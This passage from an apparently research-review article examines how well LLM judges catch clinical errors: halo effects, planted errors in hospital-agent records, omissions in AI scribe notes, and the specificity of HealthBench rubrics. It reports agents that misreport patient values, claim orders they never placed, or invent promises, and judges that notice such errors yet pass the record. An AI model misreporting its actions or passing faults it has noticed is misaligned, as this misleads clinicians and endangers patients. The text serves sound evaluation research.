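Across the 100 notes, the judge flagged an average of 35.2% of claims with the first instructions and 9.1% with the revised ones. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. A literal judge can therefore make a note-writing model look several times worse than clinicians would consider it.

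This result doesn't show that the revised judge found the right errors. Two raters can each flag a tenth of the claims without flagging any of the same ones, and Vachhani and colleagues don't report claim-by-claim agreement across the 100 notes. They changed the instructions and added the medical reference material at the same time, so the separate effect of each is unknown. They also don't name the judge model, so the result is hard to apply to other judges.

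Some of the accepted claims are questionable too. The researchers defend "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the conversation contains no vital signs. The revised judge also accepted a plan to consider referral to a stomach specialist, because guidelines recommend it if symptoms persist, although the doctor had not mentioned one. A referral may be good medicine, but a visit note is supposed to record what the doctor found and decided.

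The same note contains a subtler error. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records a "15 pack-year history". Pack-years are packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking, so the figure is correct only if he smoked a pack a day, and the conversation doesn't say how much he smoked. Doctors use pack-years to decide who should have lung-cancer screening. The published comparison doesn't include either verdict on this claim, but a judge told to accept medical rewording could easily miss this kind of mistake.

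### When one criterion affects the others

The halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of an answer, or its score for one quality, influences the scores for other qualities. It is hard to detect because some answers really are good on everything. A model with more medical knowledge may make fewer errors and also write clearer explanations, so even a perfect judge would give it higher scores for both accuracy and clarity.

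One way to test whether a judge can tell two qualities apart is to compare its scores with specialists' scores on the same answers. In the rare-disease test by Ajmal and colleagues, human raters' scores for diagnostic precision had a correlation of 0.48 with their scores for communication and 0.69 with their scores for depth of justification. If a judge's scores for communication and precision had a correlation of 0.95 on those answers, it would be separating the two qualities much less than the human raters did. The comparison is imperfect because people are also subject to the halo effect.

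Planting an error gives cleaner evidence of whether a judge can separate two criteria. Suppose a researcher takes a clear, well-organised answer and changes only the dose, making it wrong. The accuracy score should fall and the clarity score should stay the same. If the clarity score falls too, the judge is letting the error affect how it rates clarity, because the writing is just as clear as before.

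Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found that judges' scores on different criteria were almost interchangeable, although the study used general questions, not clinical ones. The questions came from Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult requests from users of a public chatbot site. Four judges compared models' answers with those of a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The judges were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1 32B, all now old. The judges were told not to mix the criteria, but the rank correlations between most pairs were above 0.93.

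With correlations that high, five scores contain little more information than one. The cause may be a halo effect, but it may also be that the better models were better at most things. Feuer and colleagues did not compare the judges' scores with human scores on the same criteria, so the correlations don't prove a halo effect. They also had the judges score each criterion separately. The scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models did not, which suggests that asking for all the scores at once was not the main cause of the correlations.

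They then tested how well the five scores explained each judge's overall verdict, using a regression:

overall verdict = constant + weighted sum of the five criterion scores + unexplained part

They also tried a version that allowed for curved relationships and interactions between criteria. It still left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% for QwQ 32B with reasoning switched on. For DeepSeek-R1 32B, it left 71% unexplained with reasoning and about 90% without.

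The DeepSeek result doesn't fit the simplest version of the halo effect. If one overall impression had determined every score, the criterion scores would have predicted the overall verdict almost perfectly. Instead, this judge gave similar scores on the different criteria, but its overall verdict was only weakly related to them. A developer who relied on the criterion scores to explain the judge's verdicts would have been misled.

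Clinical judges do not always merge criteria so completely. In the study by Ajmal and colleagues, GPT-4o mini approved few wrong diagnoses but nearly all the faulty differential reasoning, so it applied different standards to the two.

Categories of reasoning error can overlap, as criteria can. Anchoring means sticking to an early impression despite later evidence, and premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before checking the alternatives. HuatuoGPT-o1 8B's answer in the atresia case may show both. It gave duodenal atresia without accounting for the bile-free vomit, which counted against that diagnosis, and kept it even though the operation fitted the other condition better. Ajmal and colleagues' rubric has a single criterion for differential reasoning, so its scores can't show whether a judge would detect either error or tell them apart.

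### Four kinds of clinical reasoning

Clinical reasoning is a broad category. It includes working out what is wrong with the patient (diagnostic reasoning), what is likely to happen (prognostic reasoning), and what to do about it (therapeutic reasoning). Care coordination is about who should do each task and when.

The man with stomach pain needed all four kinds of reasoning. His doctor had to recognise a possible ulcer, estimate the risk that it would bleed, and avoid the penicillin-type antibiotic often used against ulcer-causing bacteria. Someone also had to follow up the test results. A judge that correctly accepts the diagnosis "peptic ulcer disease" may still miss a dangerous prescription or a test result that nobody is responsible for checking. Judges should therefore be compared with specialists separately on each kind of reasoning.

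Published studies seldom make it easy to tell whether judges can distinguish closely related clinical concepts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies. Its task categories include diagnostic support and clinical decision support, with six studies each, but prognosis and care coordination have no category of their own. All four kinds of reasoning depend on the patient's circumstances, such as other illnesses, current medicines and earlier treatment, but none of the 49 studies tested whether the judge took these into account.

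Agreement with people also varied by task, from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and from 0.47 to 0.90 for diagnostic reasoning. These ranges combine different measures of agreement, and specialists often disagree with each other about complex cases. In MedHELM, one of the reviewed projects, the intraclass correlation was 0.47 for a panel of LLM judges and 0.43 among clinicians. Even so, the range for diagnosis is too wide to infer from a good result on one diagnostic task that a judge will be reliable on another, let alone when assessing a treatment plan.

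## Which clinical errors do judges miss, and what helps them find more?

Researchers can find out which errors a judge misses with the paired test described earlier, in which they plant one mistake in a copy of a sound record and have the same judge assess both versions. Two studies from 2026 used this test on clinical records. Ghafouri planted errors in the actions of AI agents working with patient files, and Fox and colleagues planted them in notes of medical consultations.

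### Errors in an agent's actions

Ghafouri used MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks that physicians wrote for agents working in a simulated hospital record system. An agent might have to look up a patient's potassium level and order a supplement if it is low. Only three of the original tasks required a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 more.

Two agents, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, attempted each task twice. A run counted as sound only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter program that checked each step. If no run was suitable, Ghafouri used a scripted sequence of correct actions. This gave 193 sound records, 56 of them scripted.

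Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with one of eight types of error. The judges were Qwen3 8B and 32B, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B. The table shows the share of errors that the step-checking program caught and the share that a majority of the judges caught when they could see the full record.

| Planted error | Faulty records | Caught by the program | Caught by most judges |
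|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order that ignores a lab result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
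| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

The judges did best on errors visible in a single action, such as an order for the wrong patient. They did worse when they had to notice a missing action or compare an action with the evidence. A majority vote can also hide one judge's dangerous misses, such as MedGemma's failure to flag four of the nine tenfold overdoses.

The high figure for skipped lab checks needs some caution. On average, the judges flagged 95% of the records with skipped checks, but their paired discrimination for missing steps was no higher than 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the sound versions.

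### What the judge needs to see

Ghafouri varied how much of each record the judges saw. The figures below are averages across the six judges when they were told to examine each step. Discrimination here is the difference in flag rates, so chance performance is 0.

| What the judge saw | Discrimination, final answer unchanged by the error | Discrimination, final answer changed | Sound records flagged |
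|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the patient data returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer couldn't detect errors, whether or not the errors changed that answer. For example, an answer with the wrong potassium level looks as plausible as one with the right level, unless the judge can see the lab result. Even so, the judges flagged 56% of the sound records when asked for an overall assessment instead of a step-by-step check.

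Judges given the agent's actions caught some errors, such as an order for a different patient, but still wrongly flagged 39% of the sound records. Without the patient's potassium level, for example, a judge can't determine whether a potassium order was needed. Adding the patient data raised overall discrimination by 0.39 and cut false alarms to 7%. With the full record, including the agent's reasoning, overall discrimination was 0.75.

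Changing the instructions while keeping the evidence the same made much less difference, at most 0.10. Instructions mattered more in Mohammadi's customer-support test, where Qwen2.5 14B saw every step of each record. When told to check each step, it flagged every fault that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 sound records. When it was asked only about the reply, its discrimination on those faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. A judge needs to see the evidence, and may also need to be told to use it.

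### False statements by agents that acted correctly

The hardest errors for judges to catch in Ghafouri's test were misreported values, where the agent retrieved the right data but then gave a figure that contradicted it. Giving the judge the patient data raised discrimination by 0.64, because it could then compare the reported figure with the real one. But adding the agent's reasoning lowered discrimination by 0.18, to 0.45.

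Ghafouri did not test why the reasoning hurt. One possible cause is that the reasoning can repeat the false value in a confident explanation, while the true value appears only in the raw data. The judge may then follow the explanation without checking the figure.

Some judges identified the error and still passed the record. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge's explanation said that the reported value contradicted the patient's record. In those nine cases, the judge needed a rule that a misreported value is a reason to fail the record, and more evidence would not have helped. Misreported values can be serious, and they accounted for all 18 of the potentially more harmful errors that most judges missed.

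Mohammadi found a similar weakness when judging records in which a support agent did everything correctly but added an invented promise to its reply. Qwen2.5 14B, told to check each step, always flagged one of the four invented promises, but it flagged the other three in only one of 42 records, even though it had all the information it needed to reject them.

### Combining judges with a rule-based checker

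Ghafouri's step-checking program uses fixed rules to check, for example, whether the agent looked up the required lab result before placing an order, whether the dose is correct, and whether each reported value appears in the patient's data. The program caught every skipped lab check but no wrong codes, while most judges caught all the wrong codes but missed some of the skipped lab checks.

Flagging every record that either the program or a majority of judges marked as wrong caught 97% of the errors. The dozen or so errors it missed must all have been misreported values, because one of the two methods alone had caught all the errors of every other type. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% but missed all 38 records with a skipped lab check. It also needs reference answers, which the combined method doesn't.

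The 97% is probably optimistic for real use. Ghafouri had selected the sound records partly because they passed the program, so the program could not raise a false alarm on them. However, it flagged only 9 of the 587 unmodified agent runs that the grader had accepted. In those nine, the agent correctly placed no order but had not looked up the lab result that would justify the decision.

A rule can work perfectly on planted errors and still be too rigid for real agents. Mohammadi's original rules missed every case in which an agent used the wrong tool. A new rule requiring a fixed sequence of steps caught all 50 of these faults without flagging any sound record. But it flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the original rules had passed. Agents can do a task correctly in more than one order, but the scripted records contained only one.

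### How many of the warnings would be right?

Half or more of the records in these tests were faulty, but a working agent might make a serious error in only one record in a hundred. If x is the share of records that are faulty:

share of warnings that are right = (detection rate × x) / (detection rate × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x))

Gemma 3 27B, one of Ghafouri's two best judges, detected 85% of the errors and flagged about 2.6% of the records without errors. If 100 of 10,000 records contained errors, it would correctly flag 85 of them and wrongly flag about 257 of the other 9,900. Only 85 of its about 342 flags would be correct, which is the 25% that Ghafouri reported.

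This figure is uncertain because the 2.6% false-alarm rate is based on only five false alarms in 193 sound records. The true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 6%, so if one record in a hundred contained an error, the share of warnings that were correct could be between about 13% and 44%. Using the judge and the program together would find more errors, but staff would also have to deal with the false alarms from both.

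### Omissions in clinical notes

A judge can check a misreported value because it appears in the text, but an omission leaves nothing there to check. Fox and colleagues studied omissions in the notes that AI scribes write from recordings of consultations. They cite three audits of such notes, in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

Testing whether judges notice omissions requires notes known to lack a particular fact, and these were hard to make. The researchers first considered using clinicians' notes as the standard, but when a model compared 98 of them with the transcripts, it found at least one material discrepancy in every note, most often a missing fact. They therefore listed the facts from each transcript, repaired the notes to match, then removed one fact at a time. Because clinical notes often repeat facts, 44% of attempts to remove every trace of one failed a check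 by two other models.

The final test had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered fact, and 112 sound versions. The main judge was GPT-5.4, which had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers varied whether it checked only accuracy or also completeness, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. The table shows five of the eight combinations. The first two columns of figures give the paired ordering, where 0.5 is chance level.

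| Judge design | Ordering, added or altered facts | Ordering, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes or no | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy only, score | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| The same, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

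Across all eight designs, ordering scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. No design was usable on single notes. The judge that flagged 40% of the notes with omissions also flagged 32% of the sound notes.

Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same gap when it scored accuracy and completeness, with 0.96 for added or altered facts and 0.68 for omissions. It was more useful than GPT-5.4 on single notes, flagging 20% of notes with omissions and 2% of sound notes. So not every judge fails almost completely, as GPT-5.4 did, though Gemini also used a small amount of reasoning, which its provider doesn't let users switch off.

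People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions and factual mistakes at similar rates. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Why asking whether anything is missing doesn't work

A judge can check an invented allergy in a note by searching the transcript for it, but nothing in the note prompts a search for a real allergy that was left out. To answer the open question "is anything missing?", the judge has to work out everything the note should contain and notice that one item isn't there.

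Fox and colleagues take this explanation from AbsenceBench, a test outside medicine in which models compared texts with edited copies. The models found insertions much more reliably than deletions. AbsenceBench suggests that a model's attention mechanism, which links each piece of text to other pieces, has nothing to link to where text is missing. Placing a marker at each gap restored much of the lost accuracy. Markers can't help check a real note, because placing them requires already knowing what is missing.

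If the explanation is right, changing how the judge is asked should help little. Fox and colleagues tried several such changes:

- **Asking about completeness** made the judge flag more notes of both kinds.
- **Asking eight times** raised the ordering only from 0.59 to 0.63 in the best design, since extra votes reduce only random errors.
- **Rewording** had mixed results. One judge's instructions said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line slightly lowered the ordering, from 0.52 to 0.51. Adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised it to 0.56 and nearly doubled detection, from 13% to 26%, with false alarms unchanged at 12%.
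- **Automatic prompt optimisation** used a program called GEPA to rewrite the prompt repeatedly and keep the versions that scored better. Its most promising gain was 5.2 points on the consultations used to select the prompt. On new consultations, the same prompt scored 2.3 points worse than the original.

These results support the practical part of the explanation, that the judge needs something specific to look for. The researchers did not examine what happens inside the model.

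### Listing the facts and checking each one

The repair replaces the open question with many small ones. "Is anything missing?" becomes "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?", which the judge can answer by searching the note. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in five steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
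2. GPT-5.5 removes facts that are duplicated or that the transcript doesn't support. It grades the others as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. GPT-5.4 reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. GPT-5.5 looks again for the facts marked absent. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting the words in the note that state the fact.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

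The second version uses a single prompt, written by GEPA, that tells the judge to identify the important facts in the transcript, check the note for each one, and then give a score out of 10. The prompt had performed badly during the search, when GPT-5.4 had to answer without reasoning. Fox and colleagues later let the judge reason and found that it scored nearly all the sound notes exactly 10, so they flagged any note that scored lower. They ran the prompt three times and took the majority verdict.

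| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Sound notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost | 45 cents per note | 5 cents per run |

The single prompt finds more omissions than the pipeline and costs less, even when it is run three times. The pipeline raises fewer false alarms, and a clinician can check its warnings quickly because they include the missing fact and how serious it is. Both methods still miss most of the notes with omissions.

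The pipeline's last step, which flags a note if any critical fact is absent, matters as much as its list of facts. Flagging notes with a low share of facts present is less effective because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes that share, which averaged 95.3% for sound notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. In a smaller test on 47 consultations, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions, while averaging the same verdicts caught 7.6%, both at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

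The researchers also tested whether the gain came from the list, the separate questions or extra reasoning. On those 47 consultations, a judge that gave one overall rating had an ordering score of 0.57 for omissions. Giving it the list of facts raised this to 0.63, letting it reason instead raised it to 0.67, and doing both raised it to 0.70. A simpler version of the pipeline, which marked each fact present or absent without reasoning, reached 0.79. Most of the gain therefore came from having the judge assess each fact separately.

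The pipeline checks whether the transcript's facts are in the note, so it isn't designed to catch facts that the scribe invented. When it ranked notes by the share of facts present, its ordering score for added or altered facts was only 0.66, lower than any of the eight simple designs. A hospital using the pipeline would need a second judge for those errors. With the single prompt, the judge also checks each statement in the note against the transcript, and it scored 0.98 on these errors.

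### The omission that defeats both methods

Both methods fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but still appears elsewhere in the note. In one case, the examination section no longer recorded a critical finding, but the doctor's impression still mentioned it. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would predict.

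The pipeline checks whether the note contains the fact, and these notes do, so its verdict is arguably correct. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of the 61 such notes they built, the remaining mention was under a different heading, so someone who reads only the relevant section could miss it. But in 37 of them it was in the assessment or plan, which other clinicians are likely to read. How serious the omission is depends on the fact and on how people use the note. An allergy missing from the allergy list could be dangerous even if the note mentions it elsewhere. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, but have not tested this.

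### From planted omissions to real notes

The error rates changed sharply when Fox and colleagues tried the methods on notes from three commercial scribes. They used 87 notes in which a panel of models had confirmed an omission and 174 in which earlier checks had found no errors.

| Judge | Notes with confirmed omissions flagged | Notes with no known errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple design | 29.9% | 9.8% |
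| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, one run | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent from each real note, compared with 1.1 from each note built for the test. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be omissions that the earlier checks missed.

The single prompt's original cut-off relied on sound notes scoring exactly 10, but only 56% of the real notes with no known errors did. Lowering the cut-off to flag only scores below 8 gave a detection rate of 32.2% and a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A hospital would have to set its own cut-off using notes from its own scribe.

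The pipeline's explanations were more reliable than its error rates. It flagged 45 notes with confirmed omissions, and its explanations for 34 of them included a missing fact that matched one the panel had confirmed, according to a comparison of the wording. A scribe's developer could use such a warning to correct the note.

Fox and colleagues designed the pipeline they recommend, and they work at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple design disagreed, and sided with the pipeline every time. The physician didn't know which judge had given which verdict, but was also an author of the paper. The pipeline also resembles the method the researchers used to build the test notes, which could give it an advantage. That probably doesn't fully explain its results, because a simpler fact-by-fact method with different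 prompts ordered the pairs about as well. The researchers have released the prompts, test notes and verdicts so others can check their work, but no independent clinician has yet reviewed the judges' verdicts.

### Completeness without a transcript

A judge can check a scribe's note against a transcript, but it usually has to rely on its own knowledge to check an answer to a patient's question. DeLucia and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B and GPT-5 Mini as judges of the health answers and the answers on pregnancy and mental health described earlier.

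GPT-5 Mini had the best result, an AUROC of 0.66, using a five-point scale based on possible harm. No judge scored above 0.56 on the pregnancy and mental health answers. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so picking answers at random would have worked as well.

Adding worked examples and an instruction to look for gaps mostly made the judges flag more answers. On a three-point scale, Llama's detection rate on the health answers rose from 4% to 47%. Its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, but GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58 with the same change. With the examples, the judges more often noticed the omission that had concerned the clinician, but then more often dismissed it as unimportant.

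Checking answers item by item did not help here. For each question about pregnancy or mental health, a model wrote a checklist of what the answer should contain, and the judge checked the answer against it. The AUROC was 0.50 or 0.51 for all three judges. GPT-5 Mini caught every incomplete answer, but it had evidently flagged nearly all the answers, since only 34% of its warnings were right and 34% of all answers were incomplete.

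Fox and colleagues' pipeline could take its list from what the doctor and patient had said. A checklist written from the question alone depends on the model knowing which facts matter, and the judge seemed to lack that knowledge. Checklists written by clinicians might work better, but this study couldn't show it, because on the health answers that had them, the standard of completeness came from a model applying the same checklists.

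### When splitting the task helps

Splitting the task made judging worse in a study of eConsults, in which a physician sends a specialist a written question about a patient. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 answered 40 real questions from Stanford Health Care. Three physicians compared each answer with the specialist's original reply. By majority vote, they judged that 20 answers agreed with the specialist and 20 did not.

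The researchers tried two ways of automating this comparison. A direct judge read both answers and decided whether they agreed. The other method, decompose-then-verify, split the AI's answer into separate claims, checked whether the specialist's reply supported each one, and based its verdict on the share of supported claims.

The best direct judge, DeepSeek R1, had a kappa of 0.75 with the physicians' majority (95% interval 0.47 to 0.90), and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.70. Decompose-then-verify had 0.40 (0.12 to 0.65). The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 40 cases, but all four direct judges did better than decompose-then-verify. DeepSeek R1 also agreed with individual physicians (0.55 to 0.65) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.34 to 0.59), or better.

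Wu and colleagues explain why the split method did badly. It produced about 25 claims per answer, and the specialist's reply did not address 49% of them. It also gave every claim the same weight, although the physicians said one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided their verdict.

In one example from the judge's prompt, a patient who takes thyroid medication has an abnormal blood test. The specialist wants to repeat the test before changing the dose, while the AI recommends raising the dose now and retesting in four to six weeks. The two replies agree on the condition, the drug and the need for more tests, but disagree about what the doctor should do today. A judge that counted matching claims could rate them as mostly in agreement.

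Fox and colleagues' averaged scores also failed because one important fact had little effect on the total. Their pipeline avoided this by grading the facts and letting a single critical one decide the result. Similarly, the prompt for the direct judge in the eConsult study told it to reject any answer that recommended a drug or intervention the specialist had not. Part of that judge's advantage may therefore come from this rule rather than from reading the answers whole.

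Which text a method splits into claims also determines which errors it can find. Checking the candidate answer's claims against a source can reveal additions and alterations, but not omissions. Looking for the source's facts in the answer reveals omissions but not additions, so a judge needs both checks to find both kinds of error.

Splitting therefore seems most useful when the judge has a source that yields a fairly complete list, and when one serious failure is enough to fail the answer. It is less useful when the list is mostly incidental detail. In the study by Fox and colleagues, a basic method listed about 62 ungraded facts per consultation and expected a note to contain them all. It flagged 98.7% of the sound notes. For eConsults, an obvious next test is to grade the claims by importance and reject an answer if any critical claim contradicts the specialist.

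## Do more specific rubrics make judges more discriminating?

A generic criterion, such as "the answer is accurate", applies to any question, while a case-specific criterion, such as "states that the dose must be reduced in kidney failure", applies to a particular patient or question. A judge using the generic criterion has to know that the kidneys clear the drug and notice if the answer ignores this. With the specific criterion, the judge only has to look for the statement, because the rubric's author has already supplied the medical knowledge.

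HealthBench, the set of health conversations with clinician-written criteria, gives each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Negative points penalise harmful content. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is:

score = points for the criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for saying that the dose must be reduced, 4 for advising a follow-up blood test, and −6 for recommending ibuprofen, which can harm the kidneys. An answer that reduces the dose but omits the blood test and recommends ibuprofen scores (8 − 6) / 12, or 0.17. An answer that meets both positive criteria and avoids ibuprofen scores 1, even if its reduced dose is still ten times too high, because no criterion specifies a correct dose.

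### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The physicians wrote about 86% of its criteria to fit one specific question each. The rest come from a list of 34 shared criteria, which apply to a question only if at least two-thirds of the clinicians consulted found them relevant. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks from clinicians' own work, such as advising on a patient's care, writing documents and finding evidence. Its rubrics have about 2 criteria per task, compared with 11 in HealthBench.

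OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 as the judge for HealthBench because it graded best of the models the company compared. For HealthBench Professional, it uses GPT-5.4. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three newer, low-priced judges with the majority verdict of human raters on a sample of HealthBench's shared criteria. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the majority verdict 80% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76% and GPT-5.6 Luna 70%. The test didn't cover the question-specific criteria, which make up most of the benchmark.

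Judges seem to agree more when criteria are specific to the question. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 grade the same HealthBench answers. Kappa between pairs of judges was 0.75 to 0.82 on question-specific criteria and 0.31 to 0.61 on criteria shared across questions. This is agreement among models, not with physicians, but it suggests that specific criteria leave less to the judge's interpretation.

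### Three levels of specificity

Farrow and colleagues first tested whether specific rubrics help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones. They used MedHallu, a set of medical research questions, each with a correct answer and a similar but wrong one written by a model. About half the correct answers made sense only alongside the paper they came from, so the researchers dropped those and kept 490 pairs. MedHallu labels each pair easy, medium or hard, depending on how many of three strong models failed to spot the wrong answer.

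Three judges scored every answer with three kinds of rubric:

- **Generic:** 12 handwritten criteria for all questions, such as "the response must be medically accurate".
- **OpenRubrics:** about 8 criteria per question from a model that had instructions to write universal principles.
- **RubricHub:** about 29 criteria per question from several models, most of them naming particular facts.

The table gives the paired AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, with the figure for hard pairs in brackets.

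| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.58 (0.40) | 0.65 (0.50) | 0.79 (0.64) |
| OpenRubrics | 0.63 (0.51) | 0.66 (0.58) | 0.67 (0.58) |
| RubricHub | 0.79 (0.74) | 0.82 (0.77) | 0.83 (0.79) |

The gap between the best and worst judges shrank from 0.21 with the generic rubric to 0.04 with RubricHub. Qwen3-14B, the smallest judge, improved the most. With the generic rubric, it had chosen the wrong answer more often than the right one on hard pairs.

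GPT-4.1 gained much less, because it could already supply many of the relevant facts. The RubricHub criteria helped it on hard pairs, but on easy and medium pairs it did slightly better with the generic rubric. It did worst with OpenRubrics, so tailoring criteria to the question isn't enough. The criteria in the handwritten rubric that directly addressed factual accuracy gave GPT-4.1 most of its ability to tell the answers apart. Criteria about relevance and completeness contributed little, and on hard pairs they often favoured the wrong answer, which tended to sound more confident.

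To see which RubricHub criteria mattered, the researchers had a model classify all 5,633 criteria for the hard questions. It labelled 79% as fact-checking criteria, which a reference source could settle. Removing these cut GPT-4.1's paired AUROC on hard pairs from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39%. Some of the extra ties may have come from shortening the rubrics, since only about 6 of the 29 criteria per question remained.

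These results are probably close to a best case for specific rubrics, because each correct answer was the conclusion of a paper's abstract and the models writing the RubricHub criteria could read the rest of that abstract. A small program that checked whether the abstract supported each answer did almost as well as the rubrics.

Adding specific facts to a rubric also differs from lengthening its definitions. The written rules that worsened pointwise scores in the Essen audit defined general qualities, such as thoroughness, but did not specify what a particular summary should contain.

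### Errors that the rubric's author did not foresee

Farrow and colleagues next tested the rubrics that come with three benchmarks: HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, which uses real clinical cases posted online. They compiled 13 types of clinical error from published studies and revised the list with clinicians. OpenAI's o3 answered the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite added one error to a copy of each suitable answer while changing as little else as possible. This produced 6,344 pairs of original and altered answers.

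Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 HealthBench pairs. In 80% of reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In one pair, the error was recommending aspirin instead of acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child's ear infection. In children, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, which is rare but dangerous.

Most of the planted errors left the score unchanged. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in 31% of pairs, the two versions tied in 58%, and the faulty version scored higher in 11%. The paired AUROC was 0.60 on HealthBench, 0.54 on LiveMedBench and 0.52, barely better than guessing, on HealthBench Professional.

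The table shows how often the score stayed the same. Its last column gives the share of faulty HealthBench answers for which no question-specific criterion was about the error. It leaves out failures to ask for necessary information, because HealthBench had only six.

| Planted error | Unchanged, HealthBench | Unchanged, LiveMedBench | Unchanged, HealthBench Professional | No relevant criterion, HealthBench |
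|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 24% | 64% | 86% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 34% | 57% | 81% | 45% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 39% | 70% | 74% | 47% |
| Too much urgency | 42% | 67% | 88% | 47% |
| Omission | 56% | 76% | 88% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 56% | 71% | 83% | 41% |
| Invented evidence | 66% | 83% | 92% | 95% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 67% | 86% | 89% | 80% |
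| Wrong dose or schedule | 69% | 85% | 93% | 72% |
| Overgeneralisation | 70% | 83% | 90% | 64% |
| Wrong threshold or target | 72% | 80% | 91% | 88% |
| Overconfidence | 73% | 81% | 94% | 79% |
| All errors | 58% | 77% | 89% | 66% |

In one example, a judge using the same rubric gave indistinguishable scores to a safe instruction and a copy with a dose one hundred times higher. Dosage errors are a particular concern because the reviewers said that every one they saw could change the patient's care. They said the same about every wrong threshold, such as an incorrect blood-pressure target, but only half of the reviews said that invented evidence could affect care.

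A rubric can't catch an error that none of its criteria address. Physicians write the criteria before they see the answer, so they have to guess where it might go wrong. They can often tell from the question that a patient needs emergency care and write a criterion for it, but they can't list every drug, wrong dose or invented study that an answer might include. If the rubric says only "recommends paracetamol for the headache", an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol still earns the points.

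Even relevant criteria often failed to detect the error. The researchers measured how well individual criteria separated the two versions of an answer, with 0.5 again representing chance. Criteria relevant to the error scored 0.61, shared criteria 0.54 and unrelated criteria 0.51. A criterion counted as relevant to a dosage error if it mentioned the drug, even if it did not give the correct dose, so some relevant criteria were too vague to help.

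Longer rubrics produced fewer ties but did not clearly discriminate better. Among HealthBench pairs with different scores, the original answer scored higher 88% of the time when the rubric had about 2 to 6 criteria, but only 68% when it had 16 or more. The judge grades each criterion separately for each version, so its grades can differ on a criterion unrelated to the error. Each added criterion makes this more likely.

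Replacing GPT-4.1 with another judge brought only modest gains. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, the paired AUROC was 0.61 for GPT-4.1, 0.62 for GLM 5.2 and 0.66 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

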